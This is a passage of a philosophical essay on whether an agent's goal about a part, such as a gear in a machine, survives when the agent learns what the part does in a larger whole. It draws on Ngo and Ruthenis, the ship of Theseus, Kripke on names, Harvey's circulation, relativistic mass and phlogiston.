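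A 2009 blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, notes that when someone values a memento as an end, we can still ask whether it is the ultimate object of their concern or contributes value to something larger. Similarly, an agent might want its gear to turn as part of a clock it cares about, which differs from wanting the gear as a means to the clock. Moore explained that the good a means leads to could in principle exist without that means, had the laws of nature been different, whereas if a part is removed, what remains is no longer the thing that was good. He also concluded that to have value "merely as a part" is to have no value at all. By that standard, an agent that cares about the gear only as part of the clock has never had a terminal goal about the gear.

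### Weirich on adding up a world

Rationality itself might provide some of the separability that premise 1 needs. An agent can compare its options by evaluating the whole world that would result from each one. Weirich (2015), in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, divided such a world into the option's consequences and all other events, and argued that the world's intrinsic utility is compositional, meaning that the utilities of these two parts determine the utility of the whole. The argument starts from the norm that an ideal agent who is indifferent between the consequences of two options should also be indifferent between the two resulting worlds. This norm and the existence of intrinsic utilities that respect this indifference together imply compositionality.

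The clock example shows that the gear and the rest of the machine aren't Weirich's two parts. If they were, his norm would strongly support premise 1. Suppose the agent already has a frame and can order either a gear, which would complete the clock, or a bracket, which doesn't fit the frame. Each is worth 2 on its own. If the only consequence of an order is that the item arrives, the agent is indifferent between the two consequences. But it prefers the world where it orders the gear, because that world contains a clock worth 10, while the other contains a frame and a bracket worth 3 together. The agent can still follow Weirich's norm if it counts having a working clock as a consequence of ordering the gear, because the two consequences are then no longer equal. So an agent can be as ideal as Weirich requires and still care about the gear in a way that depends on the frame.

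Michael Zimmerman's *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle. But even if no organic unities exist, that would be a fact about goodness, and an agent could still want a clock more than it wants the parts.

### Learning a fact and gaining a new dependence

Premise 1 can therefore be false of a reasonable agent, but that doesn't mean the agent's values change when it learns about the whole. A's friend had assigned a value to every row of the table from the start. Suppose the friend thinks B admires A with probability 0.6, is indifferent with probability 0.3, and loathes him with probability 0.1. The expected contribution of A's pleasure is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 9.4, so the friend wants A to have it. Then the friend overhears B and becomes certain that B loathes A. The contribution drops to −5, and the friend wants the pleasure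 to end. Only the probabilities have changed, as they did when the agent learned about the pump.

Alternatively, the dependence itself may be new. An agent's utility was u(x) whatever the piston did, but after learning about the piston, the agent wants the gear to turn only when the piston is connected. It now assigns different utilities to the same states, so its utility function has changed. The facts about the machine don't force this change, so something else about the agent must have produced it. Ruthenis says an agent would have no reason to want this kind of change.

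Applying an existing value to a new fact can look the same from outside as gaining a new value. Two people might each find a pen of Lincoln's and put it in a glass case. The first has always cared about relics of emancipation and has only learned that this pen is one. The second never cared about relics until this one moved them. We could have told them apart by asking beforehand whether they would want to keep a pen with that history, since the first would have said yes and the second no.

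An agent whose world-model contains no pistons can't answer such a question about pistons, but it may know about similar connections. If it has never cared whether its gear turned a fan or nothing, that's some evidence that its goal ignores whatever the gear drives, and that any concern for the piston would be new.

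## Which gear the goal is about

The second premise of the survival argument requires the agent's description of the part to be accurate and to pick out a definite thing. An agent can always read its gear's rate correctly and still have no view about which object would count as its gear after a repair. Most of the possible shifts in the goal that Ngo listed are cases of this kind.

### A gear that wears out

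Ngo's first case is a gear that wears down. As the gear wears, the agent has to think about what makes something the same gear over time, and its answer affects how it acts. Suppose a mechanic offers to cut off each worn tooth and weld on a new one. An agent that counts the gear as the same while its shape persists will accept, but one that cares about the original metal will refuse and spend its money on better oil. The two agents would have behaved identically while the gear was new.

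The best-known puzzle of this kind is the ship of Theseus, which Thomas Hobbes put in its modern form. The Athenians repair a ship by replacing its planks until none of the old ones are left, while a man keeps the old planks and puts them back together in the same order. Both ships have a claim to be the original, but only one of them can be. *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2020) describes a conflict between continuity of form, which favors the repaired ship, and continuity of matter, which favors the one rebuilt from the old planks. If the mechanic built a second gear from the discarded metal, our two agents would look after different gears.

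Ruthenis replied that a shift in what counts as "a gear" belongs with ontological crises and violates the thought experiment's assumption that the agent has a perfect world-model. But the agent in the gear example is still studying the machine, so its model isn't perfect. A perfect model might not help anyway. If the agent knew where every atom of both gears had been at every moment, it could predict everything that either gear would do and still have no reason to call one of them its gear. It would need a rule in its goal for choosing between them, and it can't find that rule by observing the machine.

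### The gear that drives the piston

In another of Ngo's cases, the agent realizes that it cared about whichever gear drives the piston. It had thought this was gear A, but learns that it is gear B. Ruthenis called this a factual mistake and compared it to a bank transfer. You want to send money to a friend and have two account numbers, A and B, one of which belongs to a stranger. You think A is your friend's. When you learn that it is B, you send the money there instead, but your goal is still to send money to your friend.

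Ruthenis is right about an agent whose goal really was about whatever drives the piston. But the bank example is easier than the gear example. The account number is only a means of getting money to your friend, and you know who your friend is without it, so when the number turns out to be wrong, you can drop it and still try to send your friend the money. The agent has thought of its gear both as "this one here" and as "the one driving the piston", and it wants the gear to turn for its own sake, so it may have no further purpose it can use to decide which description to drop.

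A human case can be just as unclear. Suppose a woman sends money every year to Tom, who she believes pulled her out of a river. Over the years she grows fond of him. Then she learns that it was Tom's brother who saved her. She might start sending the money to the brother or keep sending it to Tom, and she could do either while knowing all the facts.

Philosophers of language have a similar dispute about names. Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke argued in 1972 that a name refers to an individual through a chain of uses that goes back to the original naming, even if the description fits someone else. In his example, most people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If a man called Schmidt had actually done the proof and Gödel had taken the credit, the descriptivist theory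 would imply that people who say "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought was clearly wrong.

Kripke allowed that a description can fix which individual a name refers to without becoming the name's meaning. Our agent may have used "the gear driving the piston" in this way, to pick out gear A once, and its goal may have been about A ever since. If so, it will still want A to turn after it learns that B drives the piston. An agent whose goal was always about whichever gear drives the piston will switch its attention to B. Both agents keep their goals after the discovery, but they look after different gears.

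Ordinary speakers don't agree about names either. *What is in a name* (2019) describes research in which undergraduates in the United States generally sided with Kripke and those in China mostly sided with the descriptivists. Later experiments found the same pattern. These experiments were about names, not wants, but they make it risky to assume that everyone who wants "that gear" to turn has the same kind of goal.

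### Learning what one valued

Ruthenis asked for an example in which an agent's value changes without the agent correcting any belief about what it values. Ngo proposed an agent that used to value the turning of one particular gear and now, without having found a mistake, values the turning of whichever gear moves the piston. It wouldn't mind if someone swapped the original gear for a copy. On Ngo's account, a part gains new functional properties when the agent models the whole machine, and the agent may come to care about these more than about the part's physical properties.

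Ruthenis thought this was reflection on a value rather than a change in it. People can't inspect their values directly, so they have to guess at them. Before anyone mentions a swap, the agent thinks its value is probably "this lump of metal should turn once a minute". When it considers the swap, it decides its value is probably "whatever drives the piston should turn once a minute". Only its model of itself has changed, not its model of the machine.

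Suppose the agent's probability for v₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and it must then choose between two plans. Under the first, the old gear turns once a minute on a test bench while the piston stands idle. Under the second, a copy of it turns once a minute and drives the piston while the old gear sits in a drawer.

| | Old gear on the bench | Copy on the piston |
|---|---|---|
| Worth according to v₁ | 1 | 0 |
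| Worth according to v₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Expected worth before reflection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected worth after reflection | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The agent's choice reverses, although on Ruthenis's account the underlying value never changed. The agent's earlier behavior could not have shown which value it had, because v₁ and v₂ are equal in every state as long as the old gear drives the piston.

This is learning only if the agent has some evidence about itself. For example, it might imagine the old gear in the drawer and notice that it feels no regret. Suppose an agent with v₁ would feel no regret with probability 0.075, and an agent with v₂ with probability 0.7. The probability of having v₁ and feeling no regret is 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06, and the probability of having v₂ and feeling none is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Feeling no regret therefore lowers the probability of v₁ from 0.8 to 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. Feeling regret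 would have raised it to 0.74 / 0.80 = 0.925.

These numbers may help tell learning from change. Before it reflects, the agent has a 0.2 chance of ending up at 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of ending up at 0.925, which averages out to the 0.8 it started with. The average matches the starting estimate for anyone who updates rationally on evidence, because someone who expected the evidence to move them in one direction on average should have moved already. So if an agent knows that thinking about machines tends to move agents like it from v₁ to v₂, and it still moves by the full amount after taking this into account, then either its first estimate was badly wrong or its value is changing. Ngo's view implies such a tendency, since he thinks agents are drawn to whichever value is simpler to define.

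A second test is whether the agent had an answer before anyone asked. In the last section, asking people in advance distinguished someone who had always cared about relics from someone who had only just started to. Here, asking might itself produce the answer. But if the agent is a program, one could copy it before anyone mentions a swap, then ask some copies about the gear in the drawer first and others about the idle piston first. If nearly all the copies give the same answer, something in the agent had probably already settled it, but if the answer depends on the order of the questions, the agent didn't discover an answer it already had.

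#### An agent that can read its own utility function

As Ruthenis noted, an agent can learn about its values in this way only if it doesn't have direct access to them. Suppose our agent does, and can see whether its utility function refers to the part with serial number 4417 (v₁) or to whatever part is connected to the piston (v₂). Then it learns nothing about its values by reflecting. If it has v₁ and later adopts v₂, its value has changed, and "I learned what I valued" is false. But v₁ gives the agent a reason not to make that change, because v₁ assigns 0 to the copy on the piston. Ngo would need to explain what else made this agent switch.

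Reading the function might not settle which gear the goal is about. The function could refer to the rate of a "target", which a separate routine identifies by detecting a toothed wheel at a certain place in a camera image. After a swap, the routine will select the copy. One could say that the agent has mistaken the copy for its gear, as you mistook a stranger's account for your friend's, or that it wants whatever toothed wheel is in that place to turn and has made no mistake. The agent might know every line of its code and still not know which description is right, because the code doesn't separate what the agent wants from how it finds it.

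#### An agent whose value was indeterminate

Ruthenis's model also assumes that there is some value for the agent to guess at. But the agent may have had only a tendency to keep its gear turning, and never had to distinguish the lump of metal from whatever drives the piston. In that case, the 0.8 is at best a forecast of what the agent will decide, not the probability of a fact about what it valued.

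This agent has filled a gap in its goal, like the agent that had to decide whether an uneven gear was good enough, and a copy with the same history could have filled it differently. "I learned what I valued" is false of this agent too, because there was nothing to learn, and "My value changed" is misleading, because the agent hasn't reversed any preference it had. Ruthenis can fairly say that neither copy wanted to abandon anything, but even perfect knowledge of the old goal wouldn't have been enough to predict which gear each copy would protect.

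### A gear that repairs itself

Ngo anticipated the objection that an agent could give no priority to a part's new functional properties. He answered with the example of a gear that repairs itself by constantly losing atoms and taking on new ones, which he admitted was implausible. No clear line separates such a gear from some other gear. If "the gear that moves the piston" has a clear and simple definition, valuing that could be much simpler.

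Suppose the gear replaces a randomly chosen thousandth of its atoms every day. Half of the original atoms will be gone after about 693 days, and nine-tenths after about 2,300 days. An agent that cares about the original metal has to decide how much of it must remain, and its old goal gives it no reason to choose half rather than a tenth. It could keep its concern proportional to the amount of original metal left, but the old goal gives it no reason to do that either.

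The agent doesn't have to define the gear by its role in moving the piston, though. It could count today's gear as the same as yesterday's if nearly all of its material carried over from one day to the next. This rule is also simple, and it allows for the gradual exchange of atoms while keeping the goal about the gear. An agent that followed it would still object to a sudden swap. Defining the gear by its function leaves some cases unclear, such as when two gears move the piston together or someone rebuilds the piston. Ngo's example shows that function can be the simplest way to identify a part, but not that it usually is. Whether the agent would switch to a functional definition also depends on how strongly it prefers simple values.

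### What people count as the same object

People's goals are often about particular things, so it matters how they decide whether something is still the same thing. In *Persistence through function preservation*, Rose (2014) ran a set of experiments comparing purpose with matter as the basis for this judgment. Participants read about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago, gradually replaced all its planks, and then built a second boat out of the old ones. Two of his friends disagree about which boat is Drifter. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the repaired boat) to 7 (the boat made of the original planks).

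One group read nothing about how well the boats worked. The second read that the repaired boat still worked perfectly as a rowboat, and the third read this about the boat made of the original planks. Other groups read similar stories about an organism and a rock. Rose analyzed 320 answers across the nine groups, with these averages:

| | Repaired object keeps the function | No function mentioned | Original parts keep the function |
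|---|---|---|---|
| Rowboat | 2.79 | 3.75 | 5.03 |
| Organism | 2.94 | 3.72 | 4.81 |
| Rock | 3.27 | 4.16 | 5.75 |

In the first version of the rowboat story, the friends wanted to borrow the boat, and participants might have assumed that John wouldn't lend anyone a broken one. So Rose repeated the experiment with friends who only wanted to paint a picture of Drifter. The rowboat averages among the 297 participants were almost the same as before, at 2.78, 3.74 and 4.85.

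In a further experiment, 168 people judged whether a rock had survived being hit with a hammer. The rock supplied nutrients to tiny worms, and a biologist hit it because the worms had begun to die. In half the versions, the rock then started feeding the worms again. On a scale where 7 meant that the rock had survived, the average rating was 5.13 for a rock pounded into dust that fed the worms and 3.53 for a rock that was only dented but didn't feed them.

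If someone wants Drifter to stay afloat for its own sake and judges like the average participant, which boat they look after will depend on which boat works, even though their beliefs about the planks are the same either way. This supports Ngo, because facts about function then help determine what the goal is about. But the support is limited, because each participant read only one version, so nobody learned the function partway through and changed their mind. Being fit to row is also different from having a role in a larger system. The rock that feeds worms is closer to the gear in this respect.

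In *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, Rose, Schaffer and Tobia (2018) compared the effect of purpose with that of improvement, rather than matter. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to say that something survives a change if the change makes it better. They asked whether purpose explained this effect. They recruited 250 people for each of four studies, and between 168 and 203 people per study passed the comprehension questions. In one story, a neighbor buys a hedge trimmer. He either replaces some of its parts with better or worse ones and keeps trimming hedges with it, or removes the parts needed for gardening and uses the rest in a sculpture.

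On a scale where 7 meant that the old trimmer still existed, the average rating was 4.68 when the trimmer kept its purpose and 3.45 when it didn't. Whether the change was for the better made no significant difference. In another story, about an institute in Nazi Germany, moral improvement had a larger effect than purpose did. But participants also rated how well each change fit the object's "true purpose", and in the causal model that best fit the data, only this rating directly affected judgments of survival in any of the four studies. The researchers acknowledge that the word "true" might have led participants to count moral approval as part of purpose. For the gear, a bigger limitation is that the neighbor also removed parts when he ended the trimmer's purpose, so that study can't separate the effect of losing the purpose from the effect of losing parts.

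Function also affects people's judgments when an object splits in two. Zeng and Rips, in *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity*, showed students 48 objects that each broke into two pieces, and asked how likely each piece was to be the original. In experiments with 58 and 32 students, pieces that kept the original's function got higher ratings. The effect was stronger when the function came from what the object was made of, as with a candle's ability to burn, than when it came from the object's shape.

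Zeng and Rips think that people use function as a clue to what has happened inside an object. If part of a candle no longer burns, the wax has probably changed. They cite experiments on a bee that behaves like a spider. Participants tended to call it a spider, but were less sure when they learned that its insides, such as its DNA, were unchanged. This interpretation supports Ruthenis's view, because an agent that already knows everything about its gear's metal doesn't need the piston as a clue to the gear's condition, so learning about the piston shouldn't change which object it cares about. The pounded rock fits this interpretation too, since dust that feeds the worms is probably still the same mineral.

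Rose concluded that philosophers should dismiss popular judgments about persistence, because they come from a mistaken habit of seeing purposes throughout nature. *What Do the Folk Think about Composition and Does it Matter?* (2017) argues against a similar conclusion about when parts make up a whole, and doubts that purpose explains people's judgments about that question. This dispute matters less for goals than for metaphysics, because if people do keep track of things by their purposes, their wants may follow those purposes even if purpose is a poor guide to what really persists.

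People also differ when purpose isn't varied. Rose, Machery and their colleagues gave the rowboat story to people in 22 locations and analyzed 2,426 answers. Overall, 64% chose the repaired boat. In Italy 82% did, while 71% of participants from the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, chose the boat made of the original planks. People on both sides were confident, with average certainty of about 79 out of 100. Participants also took a short test whose questions have intuitive but wrong answers. Of those who got every question wrong, 76% chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those who got every question right. If more reflective people are more divided, reflection probably doesn't lead everyone to the same hidden criterion.

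*How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) objected that these results don't show whether the case is a genuine puzzle, because people can disagree even when each of them finds the answer obvious. Five later studies, each with 97 to 135 participants, added the options "both" and "neither". "Both" was the most common answer in every study, chosen by 44% to 71% of participants. Many of these people explained that each boat was Drifter in a different sense. If one of them wanted Drifter to stay afloat and both boats began to sink, the goal might not determine which boat to save.

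## How scientific theories change the description of parts

Premise 2 also requires the agent's description of the part to be accurate. Ngo thinks new theories often show that such descriptions were wrong, and he bases this on an analogy with science. The argument is that scientific breakthroughs usually reshape the concepts people had for lower-level things, and agents hold their values in concepts of the same sort, so breakthroughs in an agent's understanding will usually reshape its values too.

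The "usually" in the first step is doubtful even for Ngo's own examples. Besides Newton's mechanics and Euclid's geometry, *Value systematization* lists the methods people use for arithmetic, which turned out to be examples of Turing machines (idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape). That discovery, in 1936, didn't change long division. Pupils still write the same digits in the same order, and someone who wanted long division done correctly for its own sake had no reason to revise that goal. Any list of breakthroughs will also exaggerate how often concepts change, because discoveries become famous partly by overturning old concepts.

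In most of Ngo's examples, the old and new theories also aren't related as a gear is to its machine. General relativity describes the same planets and falling stones as Newton's mechanics, but it is more accurate and covers more cases. It doesn't describe a larger machine with those planets as parts. A closer match would be a case where people described a part before they learned what the whole did.

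### The valves in the veins

In 1603 the anatomist Hieronymus Fabricius, of Padua, published a description of the valves in the veins. These thin membranes sit singly or in pairs at intervals along the veins of the limbs and open toward the trunk. Most physicians then followed the ancient doctor Galen, who taught that veins carry blood outward to the flesh, which uses it up. Fabricius concluded that the valves slow this flow and so keep blood from flooding the hands and feet.

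William Harvey, who had studied under Fabricius, explained the valves differently in 1628. He calculated that if the heart expels half an ounce of blood at each beat and beats a thousand times in half an hour, it moves 500 ounces, which is more than the whole body contains. The blood must therefore return to the heart, and Harvey argued that it does so through the veins. He tied a band around a man's arm, pressed a finger on a swollen vein, and pushed the blood above his finger up past the next valve. The emptied stretch stayed empty because the valve let no blood back down. He also noted that valves in the neck face downward, toward the heart, so their purpose can't be to stop blood from sinking to the feet.

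Fabricius's claims about the membranes, their spacing and the direction in which they open survived, but his claim about what they are for did not. An agent that wanted a certain valve to open toward the trunk would have had no reason to revise its goal after reading Harvey. But if it had wanted the valve to slow blood on its way to the hand, it would have learned that the valve had never done so.

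So far this favors Ruthenis, since the refuted claim was about the valve's role in the whole. But Fabricius also believed that blood flows outward past the valve, which is a claim about the part and its immediate surroundings. He could have tested it with a finger, as Harvey did, and he would presumably have called his description of the valve accurate. It took a new theory of the whole circulation to expose the mistake. An agent can therefore be wrongly confident that it meets premise 2, and it may discover its mistake by learning about the whole.

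### What a part does and what it is for

Philosophers who study mechanisms have tried to separate a component's activity from its role. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a component's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a system that contains it. If we want to explain how blood circulates, the heart's function is pumping, and the thumping noise it makes is irrelevant. The noise does matter if we want to explain how a doctor detects heart disease. On this account, a component can acquire a function without changing, just because someone analyzes a different system.

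Carl Craver distinguishes between describing a component by its activity in isolation, by its place in a larger mechanism, and by the parts and processes that produce the activity. For our gear, the first description is that it turns once a minute, the second is that it drives a piston, and the third is that bonds between its atoms keep it rigid. An agent can start with only the first description and add the other two later, as Ruthenis supposed.

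To explain what a system does, scientists usually divide the activity into simpler tasks and look for parts that perform them. If the parts turn out to do something else, scientists may have to change their description of what the whole system does, which William Bechtel and Robert Richardson called reconstituting the phenomenon. This happened with memory. In 1953 surgeons removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, who afterward could form almost no new memories of events. Yet over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practiced. Psychologists came to distinguish memory for events from memory for skills, which depend on different parts of the brain.

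Someone who wanted a good memory for its own sake may now have to say which kind. But in this case, a discovery about the parts changed the description of the whole. The agent in the gear example instead has a goal about a part and learns about the whole. Bechtel and Richardson's point would be a bigger problem for the agent's goal if that goal were about what the machine does and the agent then took the machine apart.

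### Fitness before and after Darwin

Ngo's example of a reshaped concept is fitness, which people before Darwin had mixed with theology. In 1802 the theologian William Paley compared living things to a watch and inferred that they had a designer. After Darwin, biologists explained organisms' good fit to their environments by natural selection, and they came to use "fitness" to mean an organism's success in leaving offspring.

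The old and new concepts of fitness usually match. A hawk with sharp eyes, for example, is both well equipped for its life and likely to have more young. The concepts differ for the antechinus, a small Australian marsupial. The males mate so frantically in a single short season that they all die soon afterward, usually before their young are born. A male may be very fit as measured by the number of its offspring, but its body is hardly well made for staying alive.

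Suppose someone had valued well-fitted creatures for their own sake. They would have learned from Darwin's theory that the fit could be explained without a designer, and from the antechinus that "well-fitted" could mean two things. Ngo is right that the old concept was under-specified, but this person wouldn't necessarily start to value reproductive success. People who admire animals today rarely want each animal to leave as many offspring as possible, and biologists who use the new concept every day don't seem to want this either.

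### One turn a minute after relativity

Ngo also suggested that learning about relativity could change the goal about the gear, because "spinning" and "minutes" depend on the observer's frame of reference. Suppose the gear turns exactly once a minute by a clock in the workshop. An observer who passes at a fraction v/c of the speed of light measures a rate of

r = √(1 − v²/c²)

turns per minute. At a tenth of the speed of light, this is √0.99, or about 0.995. If the observer wanted one turn a minute by a clock on their own ship, they would have to ask the mechanic to speed the gear up to about 1.005 turns a minute. In a day by the workshop clock, the gear would then make about seven extra turns.

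At everyday speeds, the difference is too small to matter. For a passenger who passes the workshop at 50 meters a second, the two ways of counting would take nearly 140 million years to differ by one turn.

Before 1905, people in a workshop who said "a minute" presumably meant a minute by the clocks around them, whether or not they knew that a moving clock would run at a different rate. If so, their goal of one turn a minute was already definite, and relativity only made its wording more precise. This isn't true of an agent that always wanted one turn a minute but not by any particular clock. If that agent now has to travel at a tenth of the speed of light, it has to choose between the workshop's clock and its own, because relativity only describes how the two differ.

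### Newton's mass

Mass gives the best-known example of a scientific concept that may have split. In Newtonian physics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* explains, a body's inertial mass measures how strongly it resists changes in its motion. It changes only if someone adds a part to the body or removes one. In relativity, no quantity has all of these properties. A body's proper mass is the same for every observer, but it isn't what one multiplies by velocity to get momentum. Relativistic mass is what one multiplies by velocity, and it grows as the body moves faster:

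m_rel = m_proper / √(1 − v²/c²)

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to proper mass or relativistic mass. Newton believed that mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field found nothing in Newton's usage that favored one quantity over the other. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he concluded that the word partially referred to both.

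Under Field's proposal, many of Newton's statements are still true. A statement about mass is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "Adding metal to a gear increases its mass" is true. "Mass is the same for every observer" is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither true nor false as Newton meant it.

The same rule applies to goals. Suppose an agent wants its gear to have as much mass as possible. Welding on more metal increases both relativistic mass and proper mass, so the agent should do it whichever kind it meant. Then someone offers to launch the gear at a tenth of the speed of light. Measured from the workshop, the gear's relativistic mass would rise by about 0.5%, while its proper mass would stay the same. The old goal doesn't determine whether this would be an improvement.

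Physicists themselves disagree about how to use the word. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, held that modern relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, and that it doesn't vary with velocity. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends relativistic mass alongside proper mass. He starts from the definition of mass as the resistance a particle offers to acceleration, and argues that this resistance increases with velocity. Each of them keeps a different part of the Newtonian description, which rather supports Field. (Even proper mass changes in ways Newton didn't expect. Heating a kilogram of steel by 100 degrees adds about half a billionth of a gram, although nobody has attached anything to it.)

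### Whether every concept changes

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend thought such changes went much further. Kuhn denied that Newton's and Einstein's words for mass, space and time refer to the same things. Feyerabend held that a term gets its meaning from the theory around it, so even "here is a table" might need a new interpretation after a change in a remote part of physics. According to Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, the worry was that people with rival theories would share no language for comparing them. If Feyerabend was right, learning about the piston would change what the agent means by "gear", and premise 2 would fail whenever an agent learned anything important.

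*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2010) suggests why people disagree about this. Suppose you weigh a bag of coins to count them. Each coin weighs about five grams, and the contents weigh 51. Dividing gives 10.2, but the number of coins must be whole, so you conclude that there are ten. Similarly, if the things a word could refer to are as far apart as whole numbers, small errors in a theory won't change what the word refers to. But if they are packed together like fractions, any small change in the theory may change what the word refers to.

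Norton thinks that on the first picture "mass" refers to the same property of the moon in both theories, because they agree about it almost exactly at low speeds. He says the same of temperature. Physicists once believed that heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, then learned that tiny flows in that direction occur by chance. An agent that wants a room to stay at 20 degrees can leave the thermostat alone after learning this. Norton thinks that which picture people accept depends on whether they already think scientific theories describe a reality independent of them.

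The broader claim has lost support. *The Demise of the Incommensurability Thesis* recounts the resistance to it, and *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* concludes that reference can change but that nobody has conclusively shown that a change of theory involves it. Premise 2 doesn't require settling whether it does in general. A second candidate meaning for a goal's terms is a problem if the agent would act differently under it. With mass, the agent would act differently only at high speeds, which a gear that never leaves the workshop may never reach.

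### Phlogiston and the air without it

Some theories introduce things that turn out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. When Joseph Priestley made oxygen and saw that candles burned unusually well in it, he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb a lot more. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* notes that despite this discovery, Priestley remained one of the last defenders of phlogiston.

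The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" sometimes referred to oxygen and sometimes to nothing. When Priestley described breathing the gas, he meant the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen. When he used the phrase to mean whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air, it referred to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. Kitcher can therefore say that Priestley made true statements about oxygen while believing a false theory about it. Chemists also seem to have been able to discuss the same gas despite their rival theories. According to *Reference, natural kinds and elements*, some of them used names from those theories interchangeably for it.

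Kitcher's account needs a way to tell what a term refers to on each occasion, and this is harder for a goal. Priestley could use "dephlogisticated air" to mean the gas in his apparatus on Monday and air without phlogiston on Tuesday, but an agent that wants a jar full of dephlogisticated air has the same goal on both days. If the agent wanted the gas that makes candles burn brightly, it can keep its jar of oxygen. If it mainly wanted the jar to be free of phlogiston, any jar meets that condition, even an empty one, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

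A goal about phlogiston itself fares worse. Kitcher's case against the theory, as *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes it, rests on measurements of weight, which showed that burning absorbs something from the air and doesn't release phlogiston. Nola (1980) explained how a term like "phlogiston" could enter science and later turn out to refer to nothing. But some writers think it did refer. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that it sometimes referred to hydrogen, and that to say it sometimes referred to free electrons would read modern ideas into the past. Lewowicz (2009), in *The Purloined Referent*, argues that it referred to the matter of fire, which the chemist Antoine Lavoisier kept in his own theory under the name "caloric". (Physicists later gave up caloric as well.)

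*Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) argues more generally that the phlogiston theory got some of the causal structure of the world right. For example, the theory's supporters saw that burning and rusting are the same kind of process.

Suppose an agent wanted to keep the phlogiston in a lump of charcoal and then learned modern chemistry. It could preserve the hydrogen in the charcoal, stop the charcoal from burning, or decide that its goal was impossible and do nothing. The chemistry it has learned is compatible with each of these choices.

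### Which changes threaten a goal

These cases involve four kinds of change, though a single discovery can involve more than one.

| Change | Example | A goal that survives | A goal in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added role | The gear drives a piston | The gear turns once a minute | None, if the goal is only about the part |
| Corrected description | Blood flows past the valves toward the heart | The valve opens toward the trunk | The valve slows blood on its way to the hand |
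| Split concept | "Mass" could mean two quantities | The gear stays in the workshop and gains metal | The gear has as much mass as possible, at any speed |
| Eliminated entity | There is no phlogiston | The charcoal doesn't burn | The charcoal keeps its phlogiston |

Ruthenis's gear belongs in the first row because he stipulated that the agent's model of it was correct. The example is therefore a fair test of whether an added role is enough to change a goal, but it doesn't show how often real discoveries only add a role. Harvey's discovery both added a role and corrected a description. An agent with a goal about something as complicated as fitness is more likely to face a split than one with a goal about a gear in a workshop, as Ngo said about complex values in general.

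### From beliefs to values

Even where a theory reshapes a concept, the last step of Ngo's analogy needs more support. He says that forming beliefs involves balancing simplicity against fit with the data, while forming values involves balancing simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving one's existing values and goals. He presents these processes as similar, but data and conservatism work differently.

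A scientist looks for a theory T that minimizes C(T) + E(T), where C measures complexity and E measures how badly the theory fits the data. An agent looks for values V′ that minimize C(V′) + k·D(V′, V), where D measures how far the new values are from its present values V, and k measures how conservative the agent is.

Suppose a scientist's theory has a complexity of 5 and fits perfectly, until new observations raise its misfit to 4, for a total of 9. A rival with a complexity of 7 and no misfit has a lower total, so the scientist switches to it even though it is more complicated. Something similar happened to Newton's theory of gravity. Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory could explain, and giving this discrepancy less weight would not have removed it.

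New observations can't do the same to an agent's values, because V is always at distance zero from itself. If V has a complexity of 5, its total stays at 5, and the agent will switch only to something simpler. Suppose some simpler values have a complexity of 2 and lie at a distance of 4 from V. Even if two agents know exactly the same facts, one with k = 1 gives the simpler values a total of 6 and keeps V, while one with k = 0.5 gives them a total of 4 and switches.

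Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, and that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. A chemist who felt no urge to explain why burning metal gains weight would be missing something about metal, but someone who likes both olives and custard can have no theory that covers both without missing anything about what they like.

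The analogy is stronger when a concept splits or its object turns out not to exist, because the agent may then be unable to keep V exactly as it was. Ngo thinks we should judge how simple a value is by the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, and remarks that it would be bizarre to value "doing what God wants" without believing in any gods. A person who loses their faith can't keep that value unchanged. They might come to value what their church taught about kindness, or the company of other believers, or neither. They can tell from their new beliefs that the old value needs reinterpretation, but not what should replace it.

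The agent that wanted as much mass as possible faces the same choice. Proper mass and relativistic mass may be equally close to what it wanted, and then conservatism gives no reason to prefer either. Formal methods for carrying a goal into a new model also need some rule for cases like this. Simplicity may not settle the choice either, since proper mass is the same for every observer and relativistic mass keeps the simple formula for momentum. Scientists who disagree about a theory can often do another experiment, but two agents with this goal could agree about every experiment and one would still accept the offer to send its gear off at a tenth of the speed of light while the other saw no point in it.

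## Carrying a goal into a changed model

After learning relativity, the agent that wanted mass had two candidate quantities and no utilities for the cases where they differ. Premise 3 excludes such gaps because it requires the utility function to cover every state that the new model allows. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed rules for extending an agent's beliefs and goals to a model with new states. If one of these rules determined the missing utilities, an agent could always satisfy premise 3 by following it.

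### Utilities when awareness grows

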